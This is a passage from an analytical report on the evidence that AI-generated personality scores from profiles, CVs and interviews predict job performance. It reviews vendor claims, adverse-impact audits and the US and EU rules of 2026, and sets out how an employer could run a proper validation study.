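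These results are no better than Copilot's from LinkedIn profiles. A short group discussion may give people little chance to show how carefully they work, and whoever talks most supplies most of the text. Trained human raters who read a subset of the same transcripts did slightly worse than Gemini on most traits, so the transcripts were probably the main limitation. The study concludes that the ratings alone are not enough for choosing people. Here too, the abstract reports no job-performance outcome.

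### Chatbots

A chatbot can ask everyone the same questions and score the typed replies. Fan and colleagues had students talk to one about their lives and trained software to predict their questionnaire scores from what they wrote. The predicted scores correlated 0.48 with the questionnaires on average, much higher than any of the results for CVs or LinkedIn profiles, but they predicted outcomes only weakly (low criterion-related validity). Adding them to questionnaire and admission-test scores improved the prediction of academic performance, but the study didn't follow anyone into a job.

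In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues object to using life stories in job interviews, since these can include childhood memories or political values. Their own chatbot asked 15 questions about behaviour in work situations, three for each Big Five trait. They tested it on 130 students and 88 working adults, and three trained raters scored the replies.

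People typed only about 48 words per question to the chatbot, compared with 166 in earlier spoken interviews that used the same questions. The chatbot didn't rephrase questions or ask for more detail, which kept the interviews uniform but gave people no reason to elaborate.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1, an open language model, each question and the raters' scale, and used it to score the replies. Its scores correlated 0.68 with the raters' scores for students and 0.73 for working adults. That is as good as HireVue's agreement with its raters, and Llama needed no training on labelled replies. When the researchers first tried the method on transcripts of the spoken interviews, the average correlation was only 0.48. One possible reason is that the chatbot's raters scored the same text as Llama, while the earlier interviewers had met the person.

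Llama's agreement with the raters is again weak evidence that it agrees with the person being rated. The raters' conscientiousness scores had a correlation of practically zero with the working adults' own questionnaires, and of 0.35 with the students'.

Sylvara and colleagues then tested whether adding the chatbot scores to the questionnaire scores improved predictions of six outcomes. Participants reported all six themselves: performance of their main tasks, helpful conduct, harmful conduct, job satisfaction, well-being and stress. They rated their task performance on three statements, such as "I am very competent at what I do", and the chatbot scores did not significantly improve predictions of it for any trait in either group.

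The scores were better at predicting helpful conduct. Among working adults, scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness explained an extra 8% to 10% of the variation. This fits the general finding that personality predicts helpful conduct better than it predicts performance on core tasks. But the participants described their behaviour to the chatbot and reported their own helpful conduct in the same study. Someone who tells a chatbot about helping a colleague is likely to tick "often" when asked about helping colleagues, whatever a supervisor would say. The researchers also ran about 120 such tests across the two groups and two scoring methods, so around six would have reached significance by chance alone.

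Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) compared chatbot-based personality scores with conventional tests in a hiring setting, the comparison that would matter most to an employer deciding whether to replace a questionnaire. The chatbot scores had lower predictive validity, even though they seemed less affected by people's wish to look good, which is the usual objection to questionnaires.

### What carries over to online data

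HireVue's method for scoring interviews could also be used on profiles. Researchers have already used much the same methods on CVs and Facebook posts. A vendor could hire trained raters, give them a scale that describes behaviour, and train a model on their ratings of LinkedIn profiles. Liff and colleagues suggest trying their method on résumés.

Finding good labels would be harder. HireVue's raters could compare answers to the same question, and their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.66. When trained recruiters rated Facebook profiles on structured scales, the average of two recruiters' ratings had a reliability of only 0.46. LinkedIn profiles contain more about work, so raters might agree more about them. But even with a better language model, a profile that lists "team player" and three job titles gives raters no example of teamwork to judge.

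The correlation of 0.24 with performance comes from people's answers to questions about the job, so an employer can't use it to estimate how well a score from other material, such as a LinkedIn profile, predicts sales. Results from two insurers allow a rough comparison. HireVue's interview scores correlated 0.27 with sales results at one insurer. At the insurer in Shafiq's study, the overall soft-skill score, which apparently came from stored application records, had the equivalent of a 0.03 correlation with reaching a sales target. The companies, the software and the measures of sales also differed, so the material may not explain the whole gap.

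## How vendors' claims compare with professional standards and law

A vendor that offers the insurer a conscientiousness score may well describe it as validated or as meeting professional standards. Those standards are public and specific enough for a buyer to check the claim.

### What the standards ask for

American psychologists judge employment tests mainly against two documents. One is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014 and published jointly by associations of educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). Under the *Standards*, validity depends on whether evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so a test can't be valid in general. If a vendor shows that its LinkedIn scores help salespeople write better emails, that doesn't show that the scores help an insurer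 choose claims handlers.

The joint Standards list five sources of validity evidence: a test's content, how people answer it, how its parts relate to each other, how its scores relate to other measures and outcomes, and the consequences of using it. Online data don't fit this list well because the applicant wrote the profile for some other purpose, so there are no questions for an expert to review and no answering process to study. Most of the evidence has to come from how the scores relate to other measures and to performance.

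The other document is SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which applies these ideas to hiring. A validation project normally starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of the work. At the insurer, an analyst might watch claims handlers, interview their supervisors and list the tasks, then ask experienced staff how often each task comes up and how much damage a mistake does. The analyst then identifies the knowledge, skills and traits that the important tasks need. If checking figures against policy documents takes up half the day, the insurer has a reason to look for conscientiousness and knows what to measure a year later, such as errors in settled claims.

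Under guidance SIOP added in 2023, AI-based assessments should meet the same expectations as other tests. Their scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when someone is assessed again, and be fair to different groups. Developers should also document their decisions well enough for others to check them.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, are government rules rather than professional advice. They accept three kinds of evidence, whose definitions the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the part of the Justice Department that advises the government on the law, quotes in a recent opinion:

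- Criterion-related evidence consists of data showing that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour.
- Content evidence shows that the test represents important aspects of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job.

Under the Guidelines, a vendor can't rely mainly on content evidence to support a score for personality, leadership or any other trait that a test can only infer. Construct evidence has to support both the claim that the score measures the trait and the claim that the trait is related to job performance.

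The Guidelines also ask for extensive documentation. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. They include a full description of the outcome measures, the average and spread of the scores, and any statistical corrections. Someone checking a vendor's correlation would need most of this. The Guidelines do not accept as evidence such things as a test's name, promotional literature, testimonials, or figures for how many employers use it.

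An employer too small to run its own validity study may use another employer's. Under the Guidelines, that study has to show clearly that the test is valid, and job analyses have to show that people in the two jobs do substantially the same work. The study should normally include evidence on fairness to different groups as well. SIOP's Principles also allow employers to rely on meta-analyses if the tests and jobs are similar enough. A firm that scores profiles might want to rely on the meta-analyses of conscientiousness questionnaires, but it would first have to show that its score measures the same thing, and a correlation of about 0.25 with a questionnaire doesn't show that.

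### HireVue's white paper

HireVue is a useful test case because it publishes numbers. In the white paper *HireVue's Assessment Science* (2021), Leutner, Liff and two other HireVue employees report six correlations between interview scores and what they call job-related outcomes.

| Job | Outcome | Type of study | Initial sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Safety behaviour | Concurrent | 710 | 0.34 |
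| Call-centre reservation sales | Sales | Predictive | 404 | 0.25 |
| Retail sales associate | Retention for one year | Predictive | 696 | 0.29 |
| Technology sales representative | Sales | Predictive | 380 | 0.42 |
| Flight attendant | Hiring outcomes | Predictive | 53,194 | 0.49 |
| Tutor | Clients' ratings | Predictive | 6,345 | 0.35 |

The result with the highest correlation and by far the largest sample is for hiring outcomes, which, like retention, are not job performance. The other four correlations, from 0.25 to 0.42, are for outcomes an employer would recognise as good work. If those figures are sound, they are as high as those for most conventional hiring methods.

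It is hard to tell from the white paper whether these six correlations are sound. HireVue builds its custom assessments by training a model directly on one customer's outcome data, and an example model in the paper has 13,335 features. With that many features and only 380 sales representatives, a correlation means little unless it comes from people held out of the training data. Leutner and colleagues describe cross-validation as part of their normal process and say they used held-out data for their comparisons with raters and questionnaires, but they don't say this about the six correlations. They also give only an "initial" sample size, don't explain how they chose the six customers, and don't describe a job analysis for any of the six jobs. A study submitted under the Guidelines would need to include nearly all of this missing information.

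Results for custom models also can't support HireVue's ready-made competency scores, which come from models built to predict trained raters' ratings instead of the customer's outcomes. The company's later study of those scores, which discloses much more, found an average correlation of 0.24 with performance.

In the white paper, Leutner and colleagues write that all HireVue assessments "meet strict standards of reliability and validity", but they give no reliability figure for any score. Reliability across repeat interviews was 0.72 in the later study. Leutner and colleagues also claim that open-ended questions minimise faking and cheating, but they give no data on how much applicants fake.

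The rest of the white paper's evidence comes from other people's research. The paper relies on Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, but Sackett and colleagues have since lowered that summary's estimates for interviews and cognitive tests. It cites research on Facebook and Twitter language as evidence that words reveal personality. It also reproduces correlations between personality traits and supervisors' ratings, which run from 0.08 to 0.23 for conscientiousness and from −0.08 to 0.14 for the other four traits. These correlations are weak support for the paper's claim that traditional assessments have "strong validity in predicting job performance".

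The evidence that HireVue's games measure personality is better. Scores from the games correlated 0.52 to 0.72 with a standard questionnaire, compared with an average of 0.24 for the scores Grunenberg and colleagues made from CVs. But the six correlations with job outcomes all come from interviews, not the games.

### Companies that score profiles and applications

Humantic AI and Crystal, the two profile-scoring products whose scores Rhea and colleagues found unstable, both advertise that large companies use them. The Guidelines rightly exclude this kind of evidence, since a large company can buy a tool without testing it. SHRM's survey suggests that many employers never measure whether their AI purchases work.

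Humantic AI and Crystal also report scores for the four DiSC traits. Wiley, which publishes the Everything DiSC questionnaires, advises against using DiSC for pre-employment screening because it doesn't measure a skill or aptitude specific to any job. Wiley's warning is about its own product, and the two vendors use different software, but an estimate of someone's DiSC results doesn't measure job-specific skill either. A vendor that wants employers to screen applicants with such estimates needs separate evidence that they predict performance.

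AI Synapse, the company behind the NODES scores, did much more than advertise them. Its founder, Shafiq, published results for thousands of insurance agents, even though they were unflattering to the overall score. His main omission was not describing the material the software scored. Under the Guidelines, a full description of the selection procedure is essential. Without it, another insurer can't tell whether its own applicants' data are similar enough for the results to apply.

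### Outside reviews and confidentiality

The best-known outside review, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), is now mainly historical. Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy examined the public statements of 18 companies selling algorithmic assessments. The companies disclosed little about how they had validated their products, and those that described their work on bias often used the four-fifths rule as their target. Because the review covered only public statements, it could not distinguish a company with an excellent private study from one with no study.

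Vendors have two reasonable explanations for disclosing so little. Their scoring methods are trade secrets, and the performance records usually belong to the employers. A vendor may have no right to publish a customer's sales figures, and some may never see them.

Neither explanation justifies much of what is missing. HireVue's white paper names only the employers' industries, and it could have reported how many people were in each test without revealing who the employers were. Researchers have also published results from a vendor's confidential data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, gave university researchers records from 156 employers. The agreement protected the employers' private information but didn't let pymetrics edit or veto the research. A vendor could offer buyers a validity study on the same terms. A vendor with no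 performance data can't blame confidentiality, and it shouldn't call its tool validated for predicting performance.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Vendors often publish bias audits instead. These test for adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group than for another. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Auditors also check that the gap is too large to be due to chance, usually with

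z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant.

Suppose the insurer's software passes 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for claims jobs. The impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, and z is about 2.9, so the software has an adverse impact on Black applicants for that job.

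The insurer would do much better on this test if it picked applicants at random, because every group would have about the same chance of selection and the ratio would be close to 1. Random selection would also have zero correlation with performance. The audit compares selection rates between groups and uses no information about how well anyone later did the job, so a tool can pass without predicting performance or fail despite predicting it well.

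Leutner and colleagues give an example of a vendor adjusting a model to pass. Their software removes or reduces the weight of features that contribute a lot to the gap between men's and women's scores but little to accuracy. In one model this raised the impact ratio for women from 0.76 to 0.93, while the correlation with trained raters' scores fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. (The white paper gives the original passing rates as 53% and 80%, which would make the first ratio 0.66, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.) The adjustment looks worthwhile when judged by agreement with raters, but the example has no performance data, so it doesn't show how the change affected the model's ability to predict job performance.

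The white paper also misstates the rule when it says that under the Guidelines any selection measure must show a lack of adverse impact. The Guidelines allow a test with adverse impact if the employer has validated it, and they require no validity study for a test without adverse impact. A vendor that removes adverse impact from its scores therefore also removes its customers' main legal reason to ask whether the scores predict job performance.

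### The pymetrics study

Pooling many jobs can hide adverse impact, for example if the insurer's software passes fewer Black applicants for claims jobs but more for sales jobs.

| Job | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Sales | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 |

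Each job fails the four-fifths rule, against a different group, but the pooled figures pass easily.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real data from about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Pooled across positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similar pooled results.

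The researchers then tested each position that had enough applicants who had stated their race. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) and against Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883 positions. Both figures are corrected for the number of tests, so only about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. Without that correction, 17.6% of the 772 positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

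The flagged positions were popular and received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Fortune (2026) led its report with this figure, which is easily mistaken for the share of Black applicants the software wrongly rejected. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that the software would have recommended 11,513 more of these applications if Black applicants had passed at the same rate as the most selected group. That is about 7% of all applications from Black applicants in the analysis.

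About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the study can't show how they fared. The researchers expect their count is too low, partly because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. The data come from games, so the rates may be quite different for software that scores résumés or profiles. The data also describe pymetrics as it was before or shortly after another company bought it in August 2022.

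In a study that pymetrics funded, external researchers had already inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that the models' training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. This doesn't rule out adverse impact in use, because seven models are a small sample and a model that meets a constraint on its training data can still produce unequal results among applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure validity, but their description of how pymetrics built its models raises a question about it. For each customer, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in its database. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays the games like those employees. That might be useful if the employer picked its best performers as examples. But most people in the comparison group never held the job,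 so the model gets no examples of people who did it badly, and it may learn whatever the employer's past recruiters favoured.

The study also found 42 models in use at more than one company. By the standards' logic, the second company is relying on the first one's evidence and would need a job analysis showing that the work is substantially the same. The paper doesn't report whether anyone did this analysis.

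Validity matters more when many employers share a vendor. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Some of these people may have been poor candidates for all four jobs. Others may have been good candidates whose style of play counted against them repeatedly, because pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations. But they also had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

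### US federal law in 2026

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer whose hiring practice has an adverse impact by race or sex must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Courts have sometimes examined validity studies closely. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected an employer's study partly because it compared test scores with supervisors' vague rankings, and partly because it tested experienced White workers, whereas the applicants were mostly young and inexperienced, and often not White. Both criticisms would apply to some concurrent studies that vendors publish today.

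For decades the Uniform Guidelines have described what counts as an adequate validation study, but they are now losing their official standing. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that their validation requirements conflict with Title VII and the Constitution. The Office argues that nearly every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the exemption for tests without adverse impact helps few employers. It also argues that employers will be tempted to hire by race to keep hiring rates even, because validation studies are expensive and employers can still be sued over whether the studies are good enough.

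The office would require much less evidence. It presumes that workplace requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and would hold employers liable only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". A plaintiff would also have to identify an alternative that works as well, costs no more and has less adverse impact. The opinion doesn't mention AI personality scores. Under its reasoning, the insurer could probably defend using one by arguing that careful people make better claims handlers, without showing that the score measures carefulness or predicts performance.

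The complaint about burden is partly justified. A company with 30 employees can't run a criterion-related study, and few managers could follow the documentation rules without help. But the opinion addresses what the government may demand of employers, not whether a score predicts performance. To judge that factual question, a reader would want most of the items on the Guidelines' list, as the details missing from HireVue's white paper show.

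Other parts of the government have followed the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and "based on sound job analysis". The Labor Department rescinded the regulations that had applied the Guidelines to federal contractors, effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor.

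The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has moved more slowly. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a list of intended actions that includes rescinding the Guidelines. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's version remains in the regulations until a final rule takes effect. In June the White House's regulatory office renewed the approval for record-keeping under the Guidelines until June 2029, which DirectEmployers (2026) took as a sign that contractors should keep collecting applicants' demographic data. The renewal wouldn't prevent a rescission.

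Meanwhile, the EEOC has stopped investigating adverse impact. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". The firm also writes that the Justice Department's opinion does not end liability for adverse impact. Christopher Patrick, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, told SHRM in June that the opinion changes neither the statute nor the regulations, and that applicants can still bring such claims themselves. The opinion also does not address age discrimination claims, which are an obvious risk for software that scores LinkedIn profiles because graduation dates and career histories reveal people's approximate ages.

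### City, state and European rules

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. Employers that use one must get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios, but the law doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts anything, so a tool that chose applicants at random would comply. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply an auditor with data from several employers, and that its worked example seems to merge the data. An audit of merged data could miss the adverse impact they found in individual positions. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

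Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell applicants when they use AI. Under California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, an employer's bias testing is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, and the employer must keep the related records for four years. Neither state requires a study of whether scores predict performance before an employer uses them. In California, as under Title VII, that question arises mainly when a tool has an adverse impact and the employer has to justify using it.

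The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general accuracy requirement. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. Providers of these systems must achieve a level of accuracy appropriate to the intended purpose and state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, whether or not the system disadvantages any group. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so the original date may no longer apply.

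Accuracy under the Act also depends on how the provider defines the system's purpose. A vendor might say its software estimates how trained raters would score an applicant's communication, and report a correlation of 0.66 with those raters. Even if that figure were correct, it would give the insurer no evidence that the scores predict performance in claims handling. To get that evidence, the insurer would have to ask how strongly the scores correlate with job performance, in which job, and among how many people.

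## The validation study that hiring decisions would need

Nobody seems to have published convincing evidence on whether personality scores made from online profiles predict job performance. Campion (2025), who broadly favours machine learning in hiring, concedes in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* that researchers have not yet shown that machine-scored personality predicts job performance. Scores from other machine-scored hiring tools correlate at about 0.20 with performance before corrections.

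The insurer could run the missing study alongside its normal hiring. It would have to wait about a year for the result and ignore the scores in the meantime.

### Running the study

The insurer would first analyse the claims handler's job and choose an outcome to predict. The main outcome could be each handler's error rate on claims of similar difficulty, and the second a supervisor's rating. Without this step, the insurer would probably use the annual rating it already collects. A conscientiousness score could then fail to predict that rating only because the rating mostly reflects friendliness on the phone. Mönke and Schäpers likewise advise researchers to match what they assess to the outcome, instead of relying on broad traits.

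Next, the vendor freezes the software. For an LLM product, this means fixing the model version, the prompt, the settings and the number of runs it averages. Suppose the vendor instead updates the product halfway through the year, and the new version scores everyone five points higher. People who joined after the update would have higher scores and, if the insurer measured everyone's performance on the same date, less experience. High scores would then seem to predict poor performance, purely because of the update.

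The insurer also needs a copy of each profile dated the day the person applied. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns against scoring people with information from the future. A profile copied a year later might mention a promotion to senior claims handler, and a score based on that profile would partly reflect the performance the score is supposed to predict.

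Before any performance data arrive, the researchers post a dated analysis plan that names the main score, the main outcome, the number of hires and the rules for excluding people. A tool that scores five traits, tested against four outcomes, produces 20 correlations. If all the true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant result, which a vendor could then advertise.

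Researchers can register a study even when they run it with a company. *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, Jabarian and Henkel's (2025) plan for an experiment with a recruitment firm, is dated 7 March 2025. Their registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, lists 8 March as the start date.

The software then scores every applicant, including those the insurer rejects. Without the rejected applicants' scores, the researchers can't tell how much hiring narrowed the range of scores or whether a pass mark would have had an adverse impact. They also need to count the applicants whose profiles are missing or nearly empty. If the correlation leaves these applicants out, the insurer can't use it to decide how to treat them.

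Nobody who hires or supervises the applicants should see the scores, so an outside researcher could hold them until the study ends. Recruiters who saw the scores would tend to hire low scorers only if they had some other obvious strength, so the low scorers in the study would be unusually good. Supervisors who saw them might rate high scorers more generously or give them easier cases.

Six to twelve months is a reasonable time to wait before measuring performance. New claims handlers may still be in training after one month, and many will have left after three years. The study also has to include people who leave early, using their last available rating. Suppose low scorers make more mistakes and the insurer dismisses the worst of them in month five. If the researchers analyse only those still employed in month twelve, the remaining low scorers may look about as good as everyone else.

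The validation study should analyze turnover separately from productivity. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) includes a study of algorithms trained to predict the two together. That can be useful in hiring, but a combined outcome can't show which of the two a score predicts.

### Predictive and concurrent designs

The study above is predictive. An insurer that wanted faster results could instead score its current staff, or the applications of people it hired in earlier years. Scoring past applications is still predictive in one important sense, because the applications predate the job.

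| Design | Time needed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| New applicants, followed after hiring | Hiring period plus 6 to 12 months | The software may be out of date by the end |
| Stored applications from past hires | Weeks, if performance records exist | Applicants may write differently now; the model may have learned from these people's later careers |
| Current employees (concurrent) | Weeks | Profiles already describe the current job; many poor performers have left |

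Current employees' LinkedIn profiles have the same problem as profiles copied too late, because a good claims handler may have gained a better title, more contacts and recommendations from colleagues since joining.

Stored applications avoid this, provided the software had no other access to the outcomes. The vendor may have trained its model on the same employees. The training data for an LLM released in 2026 may also include public pages about what someone hired in 2022 did next.

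The faster designs are useful as pilots. If a large study of stored applications finds a correlation close to zero, the insurer can save a year by not running the study on new applicants. A positive correlation would be a reason to run it, because new applicants are the people the insurer has to choose between.

### How many hires it takes

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true correlation is as large as they expect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of hires needed is approximately

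n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For small correlations, arctanh(r) is almost the same as r, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of hires needed.

| True correlation | Hires needed | Time for an insurer that hires 200 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 3,140 | almost 16 years |
| 0.10 | 783 | about 4 years |
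| 0.20 | 194 | about 1 year |
| 0.24 | 134 | about 8 months |

The 0.05 in the first row is roughly what an AI score would achieve through conscientiousness alone, and the 0.24 is HireVue's average for interviews.

These numbers count only hires with performance data. If a third of the hires lack that data, detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 1,175 hires instead of 783. Most published studies are far too small for that. The Facebook study by Van Iddekinge and colleagues had performance ratings for 142 graduates, which gives about a 22% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10.

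Few employers can reach 3,140 hires in one job, but several could pool their data. Sixteen insurers that each hire 200 claims handlers a year would together hire 3,200. They would all need to use the same version of the software, with no updates during the study, and the same measure of performance.

The researchers should calculate the correlation within each company and then average the results. Suppose one insurer pays more, attracts people with polished profiles and trains its staff better. Its employees would have higher scores and make fewer errors than those at other insurers. If the researchers merged the data, they would find that high scorers perform better, even if the scores predicted nothing within any company.

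Pooling also shows how much the correlation varies between companies. With 200 hires, each insurer's own estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.14. The average across all sixteen has a margin of about ±0.035 if the true correlation is the same everywhere. If the true correlations vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the margin is about ±0.06, which is too wide to distinguish an average of 0.05 from zero. Recruiting more companies would then reduce the margin, to about ±0.05 with thirty-two insurers and 100 hires at each.

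The study also needs to account for which supervisor gave each rating, because one strict supervisor can lower 30 people's ratings. Mönke and Schäpers recommend multilevel analysis for a similar problem, where a few recruiters each judge many profiles. This method separates differences between judges from differences between the people they judge.

Companies have already pooled other hiring data. One study in a paper by Koenig and colleagues used 7,017 responses from applicants to more than 50 organisations. But the researchers compared the software's scores with expert ratings of the answers, so the employers didn't have to share performance records.

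### Five tests to report

The main result is the correlation with its confidence interval, before any corrections. If the researchers find a correlation of 0.10 among 783 hires, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. The result is statistically significant, but the score could be nearly useless or almost as good as a personality questionnaire. A vendor who reports only that the score "significantly predicts performance" leaves out that range.

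The next test is incremental validity. The researchers fit a regression with everything the insurer could use:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × interview + b₂ × questionnaire + b₃ × AI score

Here b₃ is the difference in predicted performance between two applicants who have the same structured interview and questionnaire results but whose AI scores differ by one point. If b₃ is close to zero, the AI score adds almost nothing to the other two. If the interview and questionnaire together explain 17% of the variation in performance and the AI score would raise this to 18%, a study needs about 650 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

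The comparison should also match how the insurer plans to use the score. If the software will decide who gets an interview, the insurer won't have interview results at that point, so the fairer comparison is with a questionnaire or another cheap screen. The study should still include the interview, because a screen may remove only people whom the interviewers would have rejected anyway.

Researchers then check whether the score predicts performance equally well for different groups. They add two terms to a regression of performance on the score, one for group membership and one for group membership multiplied by the score. The first term shows whether people with the same score perform differently on average depending on their group. The second shows whether performance rises as much with the score in one group as in the other. Suppose claims handlers who score 72 make four errors per hundred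 claims if English is their second language and six if it is their first. The score then underrates the second-language speakers, and using the same pass mark for everyone would reject some who make fewer errors than first-language speakers who pass.

An adverse-impact audit can't detect this, because it contains no performance data. But the test needs about 1,500 hires in each group to distinguish a correlation of 0.20 in one from 0.10 in the other, so "no significant difference" among a few hundred people is weak evidence of equal prediction. The measure of performance also has to be fair. If supervisors underrate second-language speakers, a score with the same bias will appear to predict equally well. Counting errors in claims, with the handlers' names hidden, would be a better check than supervisors' ratings.

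The fourth test uses data from an employer that played no part in building the software. The CHRO Association's *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors* similarly advises companies using automated interviews to statistically evaluate the accuracy of generic products that were not trained for them. Koenig and colleagues found that scoring models can carry over to interview and simulation questions they weren't trained on, especially under certain conditions. That is encouraging for vendors that change their questions, but the researchers tested whether the scores agreed with experts' ratings. This agreement might carry over even if the prediction of job performance doesn't.

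Finally, the researchers repeat the test after each update. If they kept the dated profiles, they can rescore them with the new version and compare the new scores with performance data they already have, instead of waiting another year. Checking that the old and new scores agree is not enough. If the old score correlated 0.20 with performance and the new score correlates 0.95 with the old one, the new score's correlation with performance could mathematically be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.50.

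*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) offers a quicker check that uses résumés built from templates and can be rerun whenever the model or job description changes. Larger models generally did better in these tests, but the paper concludes that employers shouldn't assume validity even for frontier models. Such tests can catch a bad update before it affects applicants. They can't replace the comparison with real hires because they include no data on job performance.

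The insurer would also need to follow a new group of hires every few years because, as Campion notes, changing data conditions may reduce validity over time.

### What a correlation is worth

If scores and performance follow bell curves and an employer hires from the top half of the scores, the share of hires who turn out to be above-average performers is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

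An employer with many applicants can be much more selective. The top tenth of applicants score 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on average, so their expected performance is 1.75r standard deviations above the average applicant's.

| Correlation | Above-average performers when hiring the top half | Gain in average performance when hiring the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 0.09 standard deviations |
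| 0.10 | 53.2% | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 56.4% | 0.35 |
| 0.24 | 57.7% | 0.42 |
| 0.42 (structured interview) | 63.8% | 0.74 |

Suppose a claims handler who performs one standard deviation above average is worth $10,000 a year more to the insurer than an average one. Hiring the top tenth of applicants on a score that has a correlation of 0.05 with job performance would gain the insurer about $880 per hire a year, or roughly $175,000 for 200 hires. With a correlation of 0.24, the gain would be about $4,200 per hire, or $840,000 for 200. If scoring a profile costs a dollar or two, even the weaker score would gain the insurer more than it costs.

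These gains are relative to hiring at random, which few employers do. They hold only if the insurer uses no other selection method and everyone it selects accepts the job. If it already has a good interview, the gain depends on how much the score improves prediction beyond that interview (its incremental validity).

### Rejected applicants and cheap screens

The insurer's profit calculation leaves out rejected applicants. Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, sort hiring decisions into correct and incorrect acceptances and correct and incorrect rejections. An employer eventually notices an incorrect acceptance because the person does the job badly, but it never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done.

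Of 1,000 applicants, about 500 would be above-average performers. If the insurer accepts the top half on a score that correlates 0.24 with job performance, it rejects about 211 of those 500. At a correlation of 0.05 it rejects about 242, compared with 250 if it chose at random. Some good applicants will always miss out when there are too few jobs, so the score doesn't cause all of these rejections. The useful comparison is with the number that another method would have rejected.

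Employers could use the scores more mildly, by rejecting only the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants. But if the correlation between scores and job performance were 0.05, 47% of those rejected would have been above-average performers. Even at 0.24, about 37% would have been, so a low score would be a poor reason to tell applicants they are unsuited to the work.

A cheap, weakly predictive screen can still be reasonable. The company in the ICO's evidence that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 places can't interview everyone. If its realistic alternative is to read the first 500 applications and ignore the rest, using a score with a small positive correlation with job performance would lead to slightly better hires.

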